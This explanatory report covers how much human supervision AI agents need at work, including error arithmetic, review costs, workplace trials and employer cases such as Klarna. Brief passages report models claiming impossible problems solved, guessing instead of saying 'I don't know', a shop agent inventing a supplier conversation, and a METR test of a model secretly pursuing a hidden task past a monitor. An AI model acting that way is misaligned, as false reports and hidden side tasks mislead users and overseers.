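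Raising the AI's success rate from 40% to 75% saves 141 minutes per task, but raising it from 95% to 100% saves only 20. Review still takes 109 minutes, so even an instant, flawless AI would make experts at most 3.7 times as fast. An employer with a fixed amount of this work could then manage with ten experts instead of 37, which is a lot of labour substitution but not full replacement. Cheaper AI would hardly lower the cost per task, because GPT-5 cost less than a dollar and the review cost $86.

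These figures are rough and probably overstate the time needed when using GPT-5. The calculation counts a deliverable as a failure whenever the grader preferred the professional's, but other experts who reviewed GPT-5's losses rated only about 29% of them unfit for use. If an employer redid only those, the expected time would fall from 360 minutes to about 185. The calculation also leaves out that reviewers get faster with practice and that many employers have someone check a professional's work too. On the other hand, it includes no time for briefing the AI, because GDPval tasks come with complete instructions, and it assumes that the reviewer catches every failure.

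### What a missed error costs

Reviewers miss some errors, which someone then has to fix. Suppose the reviewer misses one failure in five, and each missed failure takes 40 hours of staff time to fix. The expected time then rises from 134 minutes to 154 at a 95% success rate, and from 215 to 314 at 75%. At 40% it reaches 595 minutes, and the employer would do better without AI. A fair comparison would also count the professional's own mistakes, which would make AI look somewhat better.

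Real errors vary much more in what they cost. The experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losses as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as recommending fraud or giving the wrong diagnosis. That is at most 2% of everything it produced, but one such error could cost more than the AI saved on all the other tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates leave out the cost of catastrophic errors.

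An employer can get below the floor only by leaving some work unreviewed. In the example, at a 95% success rate, each task takes an average of 125 minutes if the AI's work goes out unchecked and 154 minutes if it is reviewed. Checking saves time only if a failure leads to more than about 52 hours of work. At a 99% success rate, the threshold is about 234 hours.

So the building-supplies firm could reasonably stop checking an agent's stock reminders but still check every change to a supplier's bank details, even if the agent were equally reliable at both. As agents improve, people will probably stop checking one kind of task at a time, starting with those where mistakes do little harm. A person who is legally responsible for errors may keep checking for longer than this arithmetic suggests.

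### Small errors in long work

Long work has the same problem as a task with 20 requirements. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, and a single failure ruins the result, the work succeeds with probability p^n. At 99% reliability per step, an agent completes 10 steps 90% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes 100 steps 90% of the time. That improvement would add only 0.9 percentage points to the score on a benchmark of single steps, although it more than doubles the success rate over 100 steps.

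If an agent notices and fixes half of its errors, its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%, and if it fixes nine in ten, to 90%. Programming suits agents partly because a faulty program often produces an error message, whereas a wrong bank account number does not. The agent that ran Anthropic's office shop invented a conversation with its supplier and kept building on it until people objected.

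Failures also aren't independent of each other. For example, on software tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI.

Retrying is less useful when an agent always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others. If every task had a 50% chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one success on 87.5% of tasks. If a third of tasks always succeed, a third always fail and the rest have a 50% chance, the figure falls to 62.5%. But predictable failures are easier to manage than random ones, because an employer who learns which tasks an agent always gets right can check those lightly and leave the ones it always fails to people.

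Such dependable tasks may be rare in harder work. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested seven coding models on programming tasks in unfamiliar code, with five runs per task. Of 699 pairings of a model with a task, only 26 earned full credit on every run, and 14 earned nothing on any run. In the rest, the model earned partial credit or succeeded only sometimes, so somebody would have had to check each attempt.

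METR does not report which tasks agents can do with 99% reliability, because an accurate measurement would need many more tasks, and very short ones. Employers would want this kind of figure before they stopped checking agents' work.

### Right once, or right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google, tests whether models can do easy things consistently. Its 544 questions come in groups of four close variants, and most people can answer them without any expertise. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

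The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and scored 100% when one success in four attempts was enough. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right across repeated attempts and all the variants, so they were able to answer the questions but didn't always do so. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the best score on this stricter measure, 92.4%, to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

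The exam overstates how often models fail at simple things, because its makers kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. The pattern of errors is probably more useful to employers than the scores. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with it than with text. An accounts clerk's agent would therefore need closer checking when reading a scanned invoice than when reading the same figures in an email.

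A reviewer's work also depends on whether the AI indicates when it can't answer a question. Artificial Analysis, a firm that evaluates models, asks them factual questions on many topics. Its "hallucination rate" takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and measures the share where it gave a wrong answer instead of responding "I don't know." The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

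Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 11% of the rest (its guessing rate), or about 5% of all questions, and declined the others, so roughly one in 14 of its answers was false. A model with the same knowledge and a 50% guessing rate would give false answers to 21% of all questions, or more than a quarter of those it answered. The second model looks more helpful because it answers more questions, but someone has to check every answer to find the false ones. An agent at work can often look facts up, so these rates don't directly apply to office tasks.

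More capable models do not necessarily guess less. Carbon has more knowledge than Argon but also guesses more often. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a guessing rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, up from 50% for GPT-6 Astra. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) found that models sometimes recognise that a problem has no solution but still report it as solved. Newer models in that test were not consistently more accurate than older ones.

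### Work that passes the tests but fails the review

Automatic tests take the least human effort of any kind of check, and programming has more of them than most office work. But code can pass every test and still be unfit to use. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. Researchers then read 15 of its submissions, four of which had passed, and judged that none was ready to use.

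The main faults were in things the tests didn't cover. All 15 submissions had at least three of five kinds of problem, such as missing documentation, untidy code or too few tests of their own. The researchers estimated that the submissions that passed would take 26 minutes to repair on average, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original developers needed per task. So fixing an AI's work can be much faster than redoing it, which the GDPval calculation doesn't allow for. These estimates are very rough, since they come from four submissions and from people who didn't maintain the projects.

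METR (2026) then ran a larger study with four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that the maintainers would turn down roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests. Some had poor style, but others did not solve the problem or broke other code.

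The agents got one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a rejected change. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of passing the review. The newest of the five models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old. OpenAI points out that tests can also be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular solution. The tests had rejected a valid solution on only one of the 27 problems METR checked.

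Artificial Analysis (2026) now bases 15% of its main index on FrontierCode 2.0, a newer benchmark that measures whether a maintainer would accept an agent's code change. This is a better guide than a test score to how much supervision an agent needs, but it doesn't show how long the maintainer takes to decide.

### Did AI speed up experienced programmers?

The most direct way to measure supervision is to time people doing their work with and without AI. METR did this between February and June 2025 with experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Domenic, a participant who worked on the jsdom project, says there were 246 tasks in total.

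In METR's study, developers took 19% longer on tasks with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had thought that AI was speeding them up, according to Bowley (2026) in *METR's developer productivity research*. METR thinks its findings on code review make the slowdown slightly less surprising, since a developer who receives working but untidy code still has to fix it. The slowdown result is now out of date because the tools have changed so much. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed is still a good reason to distrust claims about time savings that rest only on users' impressions.

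METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks with AI took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. Bowley complains that some people now cite the first figure as proof of an 18% productivity boost, which METR does not claim.

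By then developers relied on AI so much that the trial was hard to run. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

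These problems remove the tasks where AI helps most, so the true speedup was probably larger than the measured one. Developers also now run several agents at once and do something else while they wait, so the time spent on any one task is hard to define. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that trials of this kind can no longer measure by how much.

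Surveys avoid these problems but again rely on people's impressions, which are unreliable. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. Looking back, respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown. That estimate was of value and the trial measured time, so both could be right, but the gap suggests that people overestimate the benefit. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

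### Handing the checking to another AI

Checking is a computer task, so an employer could have a second AI do it. Suppose an agent fails on 10% of GDPval-style tasks, and an AI reviewer catches 90% of the failures but also wrongly flags 5% of the good work. If people check only the work it flags, they review about 14% of the tasks. The expected time per task would be about 56 minutes, compared with 154 if people reviewed everything. The AI reviewer would miss failures on 1% of tasks.

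This assumes that the reviewer can spot any kind of failure. If it can't spot a fifth of the failures because it has the same blind spot as the agent, failures go undetected on 2.8% of tasks instead. Another reviewer of the same kind cuts this only to 2.1%, and adding more can't bring it below 2%.

AI checking works best where there is something definite to check. The prompt that reduced GPT-5's formatting errors on GDPval worked partly by getting the model to inspect its files as images, which it did in 97% of runs, up from 15%. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automatic grader that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between two experts, but they still recommend human graders.

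Judgement is harder to hand over to AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises a report on METR's recent tests, in which models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models also designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. An AI reviewer may be able to check a market report's sums but not judge whether the report is worth sending.

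The strength of an AI reviewer also matters. METR had one model secretly pursue a second task alongside its assigned one while another model tried to detect it, and the detection rate depended on the models' relative strength. An employer that uses a cheaper, weaker model to review its best agent may therefore get less protection than it expects.

Using a different company's model as the reviewer should help catch errors that the first model misses. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* found a correlation of only 0.42 between the task scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, where 1 would mean that the scores rose and fell together exactly. On 14 tasks their scores differed by at least 40 percentage points, so each model could do some work that the other could not. Using a different company's model is better than the arrangement in Anthropic's office shop, where the AI manager ran on the same model as the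 agent it supervised.

But models from different companies also fail on the same tasks. On the hardest ExpertCrowd-SWE task, all seven models scored between 2.3% and 2.7%. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), a deliberately difficult test of web research in several languages, put 423 questions to five models with built-in search. For 244 questions, no model gave the correct answer. For another 49, only one did, so the correct answer could not have won a majority vote. Scores like these show only that failures overlap, and a model that cannot find an answer may still recognise a wrong one. Even so, agreement between several AIs is weaker evidence than agreement between people with different training and experience.

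Some organisations already let AI work without a human checking it first. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an AI that held 546 oral exams with 247 programming students to test whether they understood their own code. The AI asked the questions and set the grades, and nobody reviewed a grade before it became official. Staff spent about 40 hours running the system over the semester, plus two to three hours per exercise reviewing its topics. Human examiners would have needed about 146 hours for the exams alone. The saving would be larger in a bigger class, because the AI does the work that grows with each student.

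Students could appeal to the teaching assistants, who then read the transcript and the code. Of the 23 appeals, 13 came from a single recurring error, which the staff corrected for every student affected. An AI can repeat one mistake across hundreds of cases, but if somebody notices it, people can fix every case at once. Appeals are an easy way to find such mistakes, though they mostly reveal errors that hurt the person who sees them. A student with an undeserved high grade has no reason to appeal. Similarly, if the building-supplies firm relied on complaints, a supplier it underpaid would call, but one it paid twice might not.

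## How can one test whether a particular job can be handed to AI?

An employer can test this by giving an AI agent the real work for several weeks, counting every hour that people still spend on it, and then removing the worker to see whether output drops. The best-known proposed tests are simpler, but an AI could pass any of them without replacing a worker, and employers could cut staff even if it failed.

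### Pass-or-fail tests

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test of machine intelligence that a machine passes if judges who exchange text with it cannot tell it from a person. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, suggested replacing it with an "employment test", which AI passes if it can do the jobs people ordinarily do. He proposed measuring progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces Nilsson's sample of jobs, which includes paralegal, proofreader, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor.

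Nilsson allowed that a job could count as automatable even if nobody had automated it, partly because many of today's jobs will probably disappear anyway. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, suggests listing economically important jobs and giving machines a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a US commercial driver's licence.

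An AI could pass an accounts exam without replacing anyone, because the exam may not cover the firm's unwritten procedures or its reasons for wanting a person in the role. Employers can also cut staff even when AI fails the test, as when the accounts office in the earlier example went from five clerks to three.

Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, prefers to test business results. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman, 2023), he proposes giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The AI would have to design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run marketing. A person would still approve some steps, open the bank account and sign the documents. In January 2026, Suleyman specified that the AI must make the money legally, according to *Can AI take $100,000 & legally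 turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026).

Hackaday's *The Turing Test Is Dead, Long Live the Turing Test* (2023) objects that most people would fail this test too. An agent could pay every supplier correctly for years and not know what to sell online, so failure is little evidence about whether AI can do the accounts clerk's job. Unless it was luck, a pass would show that AI can combine many kinds of work. If 1,000 agents each had a 1-in-500 chance of passing, there would be an 86% chance that at least one would pass. The test therefore needs a limit on the number of attempts.

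Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, favours an "economic Turing test", which he says he did not invent. In an interview transcribed as *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025), he describes an employer who contracts an agent for one to three months and then decides whether to hire it. If the employer says yes and the agent turns out to be a machine, it has passed for that role. Mann would call AI transformative once it passed for about half of a basket of jobs, weighted by money. Because of the weighting, if the basket held ten jobs paying $40,000 and two paying $200,000, an AI could reach half by passing for only the two better-paid jobs.

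This test is the closest of the three to an employer's decision because the work is real and lasts for months. But a growing company might hire the agent and keep all its staff. Managers also expect to help newcomers, so they might not notice that the agent will always need the same help. Colleagues might also recognize an agent as AI because it answers in four seconds or avoids video calls, even if it does enough of the work for the team to shrink.

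### Exams written for people

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has explored testing AI with exams that workers already take. *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* (Kalamova) describes 13 tasks from German and US tests for six occupations, including dental medical assistant, cosmetologist and technical product designer. In July 2022, 12 computer scientists rated how confident they were that AI could do each task, but no AI took the tests. Their average confidence per task ranged from 10% to 92%. A majority thought AI could do four of the tasks and could not do five, with no majority on the other four.

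The experts often had to guess what a task involved. For example, one task was to make a 3D computer model of an unspecified part. Tasks with short descriptions mostly got higher ratings, perhaps because the missing details made them look easier, though some may really have been easier. In a second round, the experts rated the capabilities behind each task and found the categories confusing. The OECD then decided to explore other uses for the tasks. These ratings predate ChatGPT and don't show what current agents can do, but vague descriptions would cause the same problem in any test based on a written job description.

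Having an AI sit the exams would not fully solve the problem. The computer scientist Ernest Davis points out in another OECD paper that people who design tests for humans assume the test-taker has the basic features of human intelligence. An examiner who watches a trainee reconcile an account can assume the trainee will remember doing it next week, but cannot safely assume the same of an AI agent. Davis adds that new technology often transforms a whole process instead of copying what people did. An AI could fail an exam in reading paper invoices even though the firm no longer needs that skill, because its suppliers have all switched to sending data.

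### A trial in the workplace

A more useful test begins with the employer's records. In *The Last Human Gate*, a study of automating companies' internal project reviews, Canale (2026) recommends starting from a department's obligations instead of a list of job titles. For the accounts clerk, the firm would go through several months of email, accounting entries, phone logs and calendar appointments, and list what the clerk did and for whom. This should reveal work that the job description leaves out, such as calming a supplier whose payment is late. Epoch AI has suggested sorting AI companies' usage logs by type of task, and software could sort the clerk's messages in a similar way.

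The firm should decide what counts as acceptable work before the agent starts. In the test procedure described in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), researchers set the tasks and acceptance criteria in advance, ignore the agent's own report of success, and use a separate script to recalculate each result. In an accounts trial, the firm would similarly check payments against the bank statement, not the agent's summary of what it paid. The procedure also lets researchers repeat a run stopped by an equipment fault. An accounts trial should be stricter about reruns, since clerks also have to cope when the bank's website is down.

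Grading every item would take too long, but a random sample would consist mostly of routine invoices. If 15 of 800 monthly items are changes to suppliers' bank details, a random sample of 200 would include about four of them. A better sample would give time-consuming items a higher chance of selection and include every item where a mistake could do serious harm. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) uses a scale of failure risk that could help identify those items. The lowest level covers easily fixed mistakes, such as typos in a draft, and the next covers minor harm, such as sending an incorrect internal email. For the accounts clerk, paying a fraudster would be near the top.

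The agent also needs the access and instructions that a new employee would get. Canale describes two versions of a project whose 26 Word documents contain identical text. The correct decision is to approve one and send the other back, because a separate data file shows different results for the supplier checks. Neither a person nor an AI could get both right from the Word documents alone. An agent without access to the delivery records might fail for the same reason, which would show only that the employer had set up the trial badly.

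Requests should then arrive live, in whatever order and wording people send them, for long enough to include the end of a month. During the first few weeks, the firm could randomly assign each request to the agent or the clerk. An experienced clerk from another branch would grade the results without knowing who produced them, after someone had removed obvious clues such as the agent's name or writing style. The grader should also count the clerk's mistakes, because the agent only has to match the clerk's actual performance.

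The employer must also choose which of the agent's results a person will check, and test that rule on new cases. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, did this with AI agents that audited patient records. Each agent gave a confidence level with each answer, and answers below a chosen level went to human review. The researchers picked the rule that needed the least human review to meet a reliability target, then tested it unchanged on cases they had held back. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. An accounts department would need a much higher target, but the comparison shows that accuracy alone is not enough to predict how much checking an agent will need.

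Everyone who helps the agent should log the time they spend, including the finance manager who answers its questions. Canale divides the remaining human work into four parts: exceptions the agent passes on, routine review, rework, and upkeep such as changing instructions when a policy changes. The share of cases AI handles doesn't determine how much human work remains. In Canale's illustration, departments with a workload equal to 140 full-time staff leave about 23% of their cases to people, but they need anywhere from 44 to 169 staff, depending on the assumptions about the four parts.

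Finally, the employer takes the clerk off the job. Running an agent alongside the clerk can reveal the agent's mistakes, but as Canale notes, it does not show that the agent can replace the clerk, because the clerk is still doing the work. While the clerk is off the job, the firm should watch for late payments, complaints, a growing backlog and colleagues quietly doing the clerk's work. It should keep watching for a month or two afterwards, since a missed tax form or a duplicate payment may take that long to surface.

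### An invented example: 160 hours of accounts work

The figures in this example are hypothetical. A clerk at the building-supplies firm works 160 hours a month and handles 800 items, mostly invoices and suppliers' questions. In the first month of the trial, the firm splits the items between the agent and the clerk and finds their work about equally good. In the second month, every item goes to the agent first. The agent completes 680 of them, or 85%, and passes the other 120 to the clerk.

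Those 120 were always the difficult ones, such as invoices that do not match the delivery. They used to take 36 minutes each, compared with about eight minutes for the rest. They now take 45 minutes, because the clerk first has to work out what the agent has already done.

| Human work per month | Before | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 680 routine items | 88 hours | 17 hours, for a 90-second check of each |
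| 120 awkward items | 72 hours | 90 hours |
| Correcting the agent's mistakes | None | 8 hours |
| Updating instructions and access | None | 10 hours |
| Total | 160 hours | 125 hours |

The agent completes 85% of the items but saves only 35 hours, or 22% of the clerk's time. The firm should hand over the routine items and keep the clerk, who could spend the 35 hours chasing customers who owe money. A faster agent would change little. Even dropping the routine checks would save only 17 hours, whereas the awkward items take 72% of the clerk's remaining time. The firm should find out why the agent passes them on, and whether better access or clearer notes would help.

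A larger firm might reach a different decision with the same agent. Five such clerks would have 625 hours of work left between them. Four people could do that work, so the firm would cut one job.

The firm also has to compare total costs. If an hour of the clerk's time costs $40, the agent saves $1,400 a month. The AI and its software cost $500 a month, which leaves $900. If setting up and running the trial took 120 hours of staff time at the same rate, the firm would need more than five months to recover the $4,800. It should also subtract the expected cost of serious mistakes. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) adds a charge for risk to the cost of both the worker and the AI, and its condition for replacing the worker is that the AI still costs less.

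In the third month, the firm moves the clerk to other work for the 35 hours and requires any help to be logged. If suppliers still get paid on time and the books balance, the saving is real. If the finance manager starts staying late, some of the work has moved to the manager. Without the clerk, 120 items a month would go unfinished, so the firm already knows the agent can't do the whole job and doesn't need to withdraw the clerk completely to find out.

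### Ruling out rare failures

Suppose the agent completes 1,360 items in the second and third months without a serious mistake. It may still make serious mistakes occasionally, because a short trial can easily miss rare ones.

If the failure rate is p and failures are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n items is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n items without a failure, an employer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence level, seeing no failures in 300 items rules out rates above about 1%, and ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

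For the firm's 1,360 items, the limit is 0.22%, or 1.5 serious mistakes a month. If each costs $5,000, they could cost up to $7,500 a month, far more than the $900 the agent saves. The true rate may be much lower, but the firm cannot tell from the trial. To be confident that such mistakes cost less than $900 a month, it would need almost 17 months without a serious mistake. It should also check how often the clerk makes such mistakes, since only the additional ones result from using the agent.

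Few firms will run a trial for 17 months, and the model would probably be obsolete before the trial ended. Anthropic went from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in five months. Canale recommends repeating the relevant acceptance checks whenever the model, the policy or the source of information changes. Earlier results give some reason for confidence in the new version, but the firm cannot simply add the old version's clean record to the new version's.

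Planting dangerous cases is much quicker than waiting for them. The firm could send the agent 300 realistic but fake requests to change a supplier's bank details, with safeguards so that no money leaves. If the agent catches them all, it probably misses fewer than 1% of such requests. With two real attempts a year, at most one fraud would succeed every 50 years on average. This estimate holds only if the fakes resemble what real fraudsters send and differ from each other. Three hundred versions of one email are closer to a single test, and Chatrath and colleagues do not count repeated runs of one task as separate cases. Planted tests also cannot reveal a kind of mistake that nobody has thought of.

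### A function, a job or an occupation

A job function, such as paying suppliers, is the easiest to test. The requests come through a few known channels, the firm can describe a good result, and a test of a month or two may be enough. The clerk can keep doing everything else, which makes the test easy to stop if the agent does badly.

A test of the whole job has to include every function and the work between them, such as deciding whether payroll or an angry supplier comes first. It should last at least a quarter and ideally include the end of the financial year. The clerk has to be absent and not answering messages from home. An agent could pass separate tests of payments, payroll and stock records and still fail the test of the whole job, because those tests didn't check whether it would notice that a stock shortage explained a payment dispute.

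No single employer can test a whole occupation. Researchers would need to sample accounts clerks across many large and small firms and weight the results by how many people do each kind of job. Canale warns against generalising from a convenience sample of successful projects and wants the sample to include organisations where integration fails. By the same 3/n rule, an agent that passed in all of 30 randomly chosen jobs could still fail in up to about 10% of the occupation. Where possible, researchers should also choose at random which firms adopt the agent first, to separate its effect from that of falling demand or outsourcing.

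Ratings are much cheaper than trials and can help decide where to run them. For *The Delegation Divide* (2026), two Claude models estimated how much of the working time spent on each occupational task an agent could take over. They also marked tasks that depend on systems, data or places an agent would not normally reach. But these ratings are an AI's opinions about written task descriptions, and the OECD had a lot of trouble with this kind of evidence.

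### Costs, ethics and withheld knowledge

A proper trial may cost more than it is worth if the job belongs to just one clerk. The firm pays for both the agent and the clerk during the trial, and grading 200 items at ten minutes each takes another 33 hours. Large employers can spread these costs, and the upkeep, over more work. In one of Canale's calculations, supporting an AI reviewer takes 66 hours a month. Using the reviewer raises total human work by 45% for a type of case that arrives five times a month, but reduces it by 7% if there are 95 such cases. A small firm might do better to rely on a trial at a similar company and test only its own riskiest tasks.

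The trial also affects people who did not ask for it. Going through a clerk's emails to list the work is a form of surveillance, and a supplier may care a lot whether an AI agent is handling its overdue payment. The employer should tell both of them about the trial. Grading can still be blind, because graders can know that AI did some of the work without knowing which items. The employer should also limit how much money the agent can send without approval, and count the time spent approving payments as human help.

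If the trial succeeds, the clerk may lose the job. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) points out that the WARN Act, which requires US employers to give advance notice of mass layoffs, does not cover the gradual cuts that the paper considers more typical of AI agents. It recommends that employers voluntarily disclose their plans and warn affected workers early enough for them to get help before losing their jobs.

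This risk gives the clerk a good reason to withhold knowledge. The clerk may be the only person who knows that one supplier always sends its invoices twice, and an agent without this information will pay twice. The employer might then conclude that the agent is incapable, when it only lacked a one-sentence instruction. The clerk could also work unusually hard during the comparison, or log every question from the agent as a long interruption. Managers who pushed for the purchase have the opposite incentive, and may fix the agent's mistakes in the evening without recording the time.

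The firm can reduce these biases by taking its baseline from records made before it announced the trial, and by having someone with no stake in the result check the time logs. It could also pay the clerk for writing down procedures and guarantee the clerk's job for a year or two, whatever the result. A guarantee delays some of the savings, but without one the firm is asking the clerk to help build a replacement for nothing in return.

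## What have employers replaced, and where did they stop?

Employers have gone furthest in replacing work that comes in separate pieces and is easy to correct, such as customer chats, freelance articles and translations. They have made much of this reduction in human work by not hiring or by buying less from contractors, so there have been fewer dismissals than the headlines suggest. Most of the figures come from the companies themselves, some of which sell AI or were preparing to sell shares.

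### Customer support

Both sides of the debate cite Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers buy now and pay later. In early 2024 it added an AI assistant to its customer chat. In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* (2024), chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said that the assistant handled two-thirds of chat inquiries and did the work of about 700 full-time agents. Those agents worked for outside suppliers, so any dismissals would have happened there rather than at Klarna. Klarna's average need for the suppliers' agents had fallen from 3,000 to a little over 2,000. The $40 million saving that Klarna reported was a forecast, based on the difference between its budget for the suppliers that year and what it now expected to pay them.

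Klarna's own staff shrank too, because it stopped hiring in autumn 2023. The Star's *Sweden's Klarna says AI chatbots help shrink headcount* (2024) reports a fall from about 5,000 positions to 3,800 in a year, almost all through people leaving. A hiring freeze shrinks any company, whether or not AI takes over the leavers' work, but revenue per employee also rose by 73%. In May 2026, City AM's *Klarna swings back to profit after delivering second $1bn quarter* reported a 50% reduction since the beginning of 2022 and linked it to AI. Counting from then is misleading because it includes around 800 people Klarna laid off in 2022. Siemiatkowski blamed those layoffs on a change in investor sentiment, and none of the people laid off were customer service agents.

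In May 2025 Klarna began recruiting people for customer support again, and many headlines said its AI experiment had failed. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Klarna still did not replace employees who left, and that the freelance service agents were an exception. Klarna's CEO, Siemiatkowski, denied that the company was retreating and said AI was getting more of the support work (OODA Loop, *Klarna CEO*). Later that year he said the AI assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, up from 700 at the start of the year (CX Dive, 2025). So Klarna seems to have added people on what Siemiatkowski called "Uber type" terms without taking work away from the assistant.

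Klarna's accounts are better evidence than these agent equivalents, though less impressive. CX Dive notes that Klarna credited the assistant with saving $60 million, yet customer service and operations cost $50 million in the third quarter of 2025, up from $42 million a year earlier. Klarna also had 32% more active users, so the quarterly cost per user fell by about a tenth, from 49 cents to 44 cents. Costs might have risen much more without the assistant, but nobody outside Klarna can tell how much. The figure of 853 agents also depends on what would have happened without the assistant. It presumably counts each chat as one that a person would otherwise have answered, but customers may ask more questions when the answers are instant.

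Klarna says customers are as satisfied with its assistant as with human agents, but Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that customers complained of generic answers and that the assistant could not handle more complicated questions. Both could be right, because an assistant that gets mostly easy questions can match human agents' average satisfaction score while doing worse on the hard ones.

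Klarna remains committed to AI in late 2026. Its *Q2 2026 Earnings Release* (2026) shows that revenue grew 27% year over year, while operating expenses excluding transaction costs grew 16%. Klarna partly credits AI for this. Those expenses cover many things, including marketing around the football World Cup, so they provide little evidence about customer support.

Salesforce, a US business software company, made a larger claim. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that AI agents had let it reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. The company said it had moved hundreds of employees into other work, such as sales, but those moves account for only part of the reduction of about 4,000. Salesforce also sells these agents, so it has a commercial interest in reporting a large reduction.

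In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new AI voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union took the matter to Australia's workplace tribunal and said that calls were increasing, with team leaders answering phones and staff working overtime. In August the bank admitted that it had been wrong to consider the jobs redundant, apologised, and let the employees stay. The case is small, but it is one of the few where people outside management checked the company's claim. The employees knew how busy the phones were, and they had a union that could challenge the bank.

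### Two rewrites of large programs

Programmers use Bun to run software written in JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) how Anthropic's Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, supervised by one engineer. The work averaged about 34 lines a minute around the clock, so the engineer can't have read more than a small part of the result. Supervising at that speed means directing the Claude agents, deciding how to check their output and looking into whatever breaks.

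Translating a program suits this way of working unusually well, because the old program shows what the new one should do and the same tests can often check both. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so this is another case of a company reporting on its own product.

GitHub, the code-sharing platform owned by Microsoft, rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months (*The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, Engineer's Codex, 2026). One engineer led most of the work, with a team in support, and put the AI bill at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line. The engineer estimated that the work would once have taken a whole team a year or two. If that team had consisted of six people who cost $200,000 a year each, it would have cost between $1.2 million and $2.4 million, so the AI bill, which excludes the supporting team's time, would be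 a tenth of that or less.

It is less clear that either project took work away from anyone. The comparison with a team assumes that GitHub would have paid for the rewrite anyway, but companies have usually avoided rewriting large programs because it takes years and gives customers little new. Some of this work was probably worth paying for only because the price fell. An employer with a fixed list of such projects could still do them with far fewer engineers.

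### Freelancers, one job at a time

If AI substitutes for labour anywhere, it should do so first in freelance work. A company that buys articles or translations from freelancers can try AI on the next one and go back to the freelancer if the result is bad. It owes the freelancer no notice or severance pay, and the freelancer never needed access to much of the company's data. Replacing an employee is harder because the company has to reorganise the rest of the job.

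*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) summarises research on online marketplaces in which demand for writing and translation fell by 20% to 50%, while demand for skills such as building chatbots held steady or grew. These results suggest that buyers replaced some freelancers with AI, but the studies followed freelancers and job postings, so they could not confirm that buyers had made the switch.

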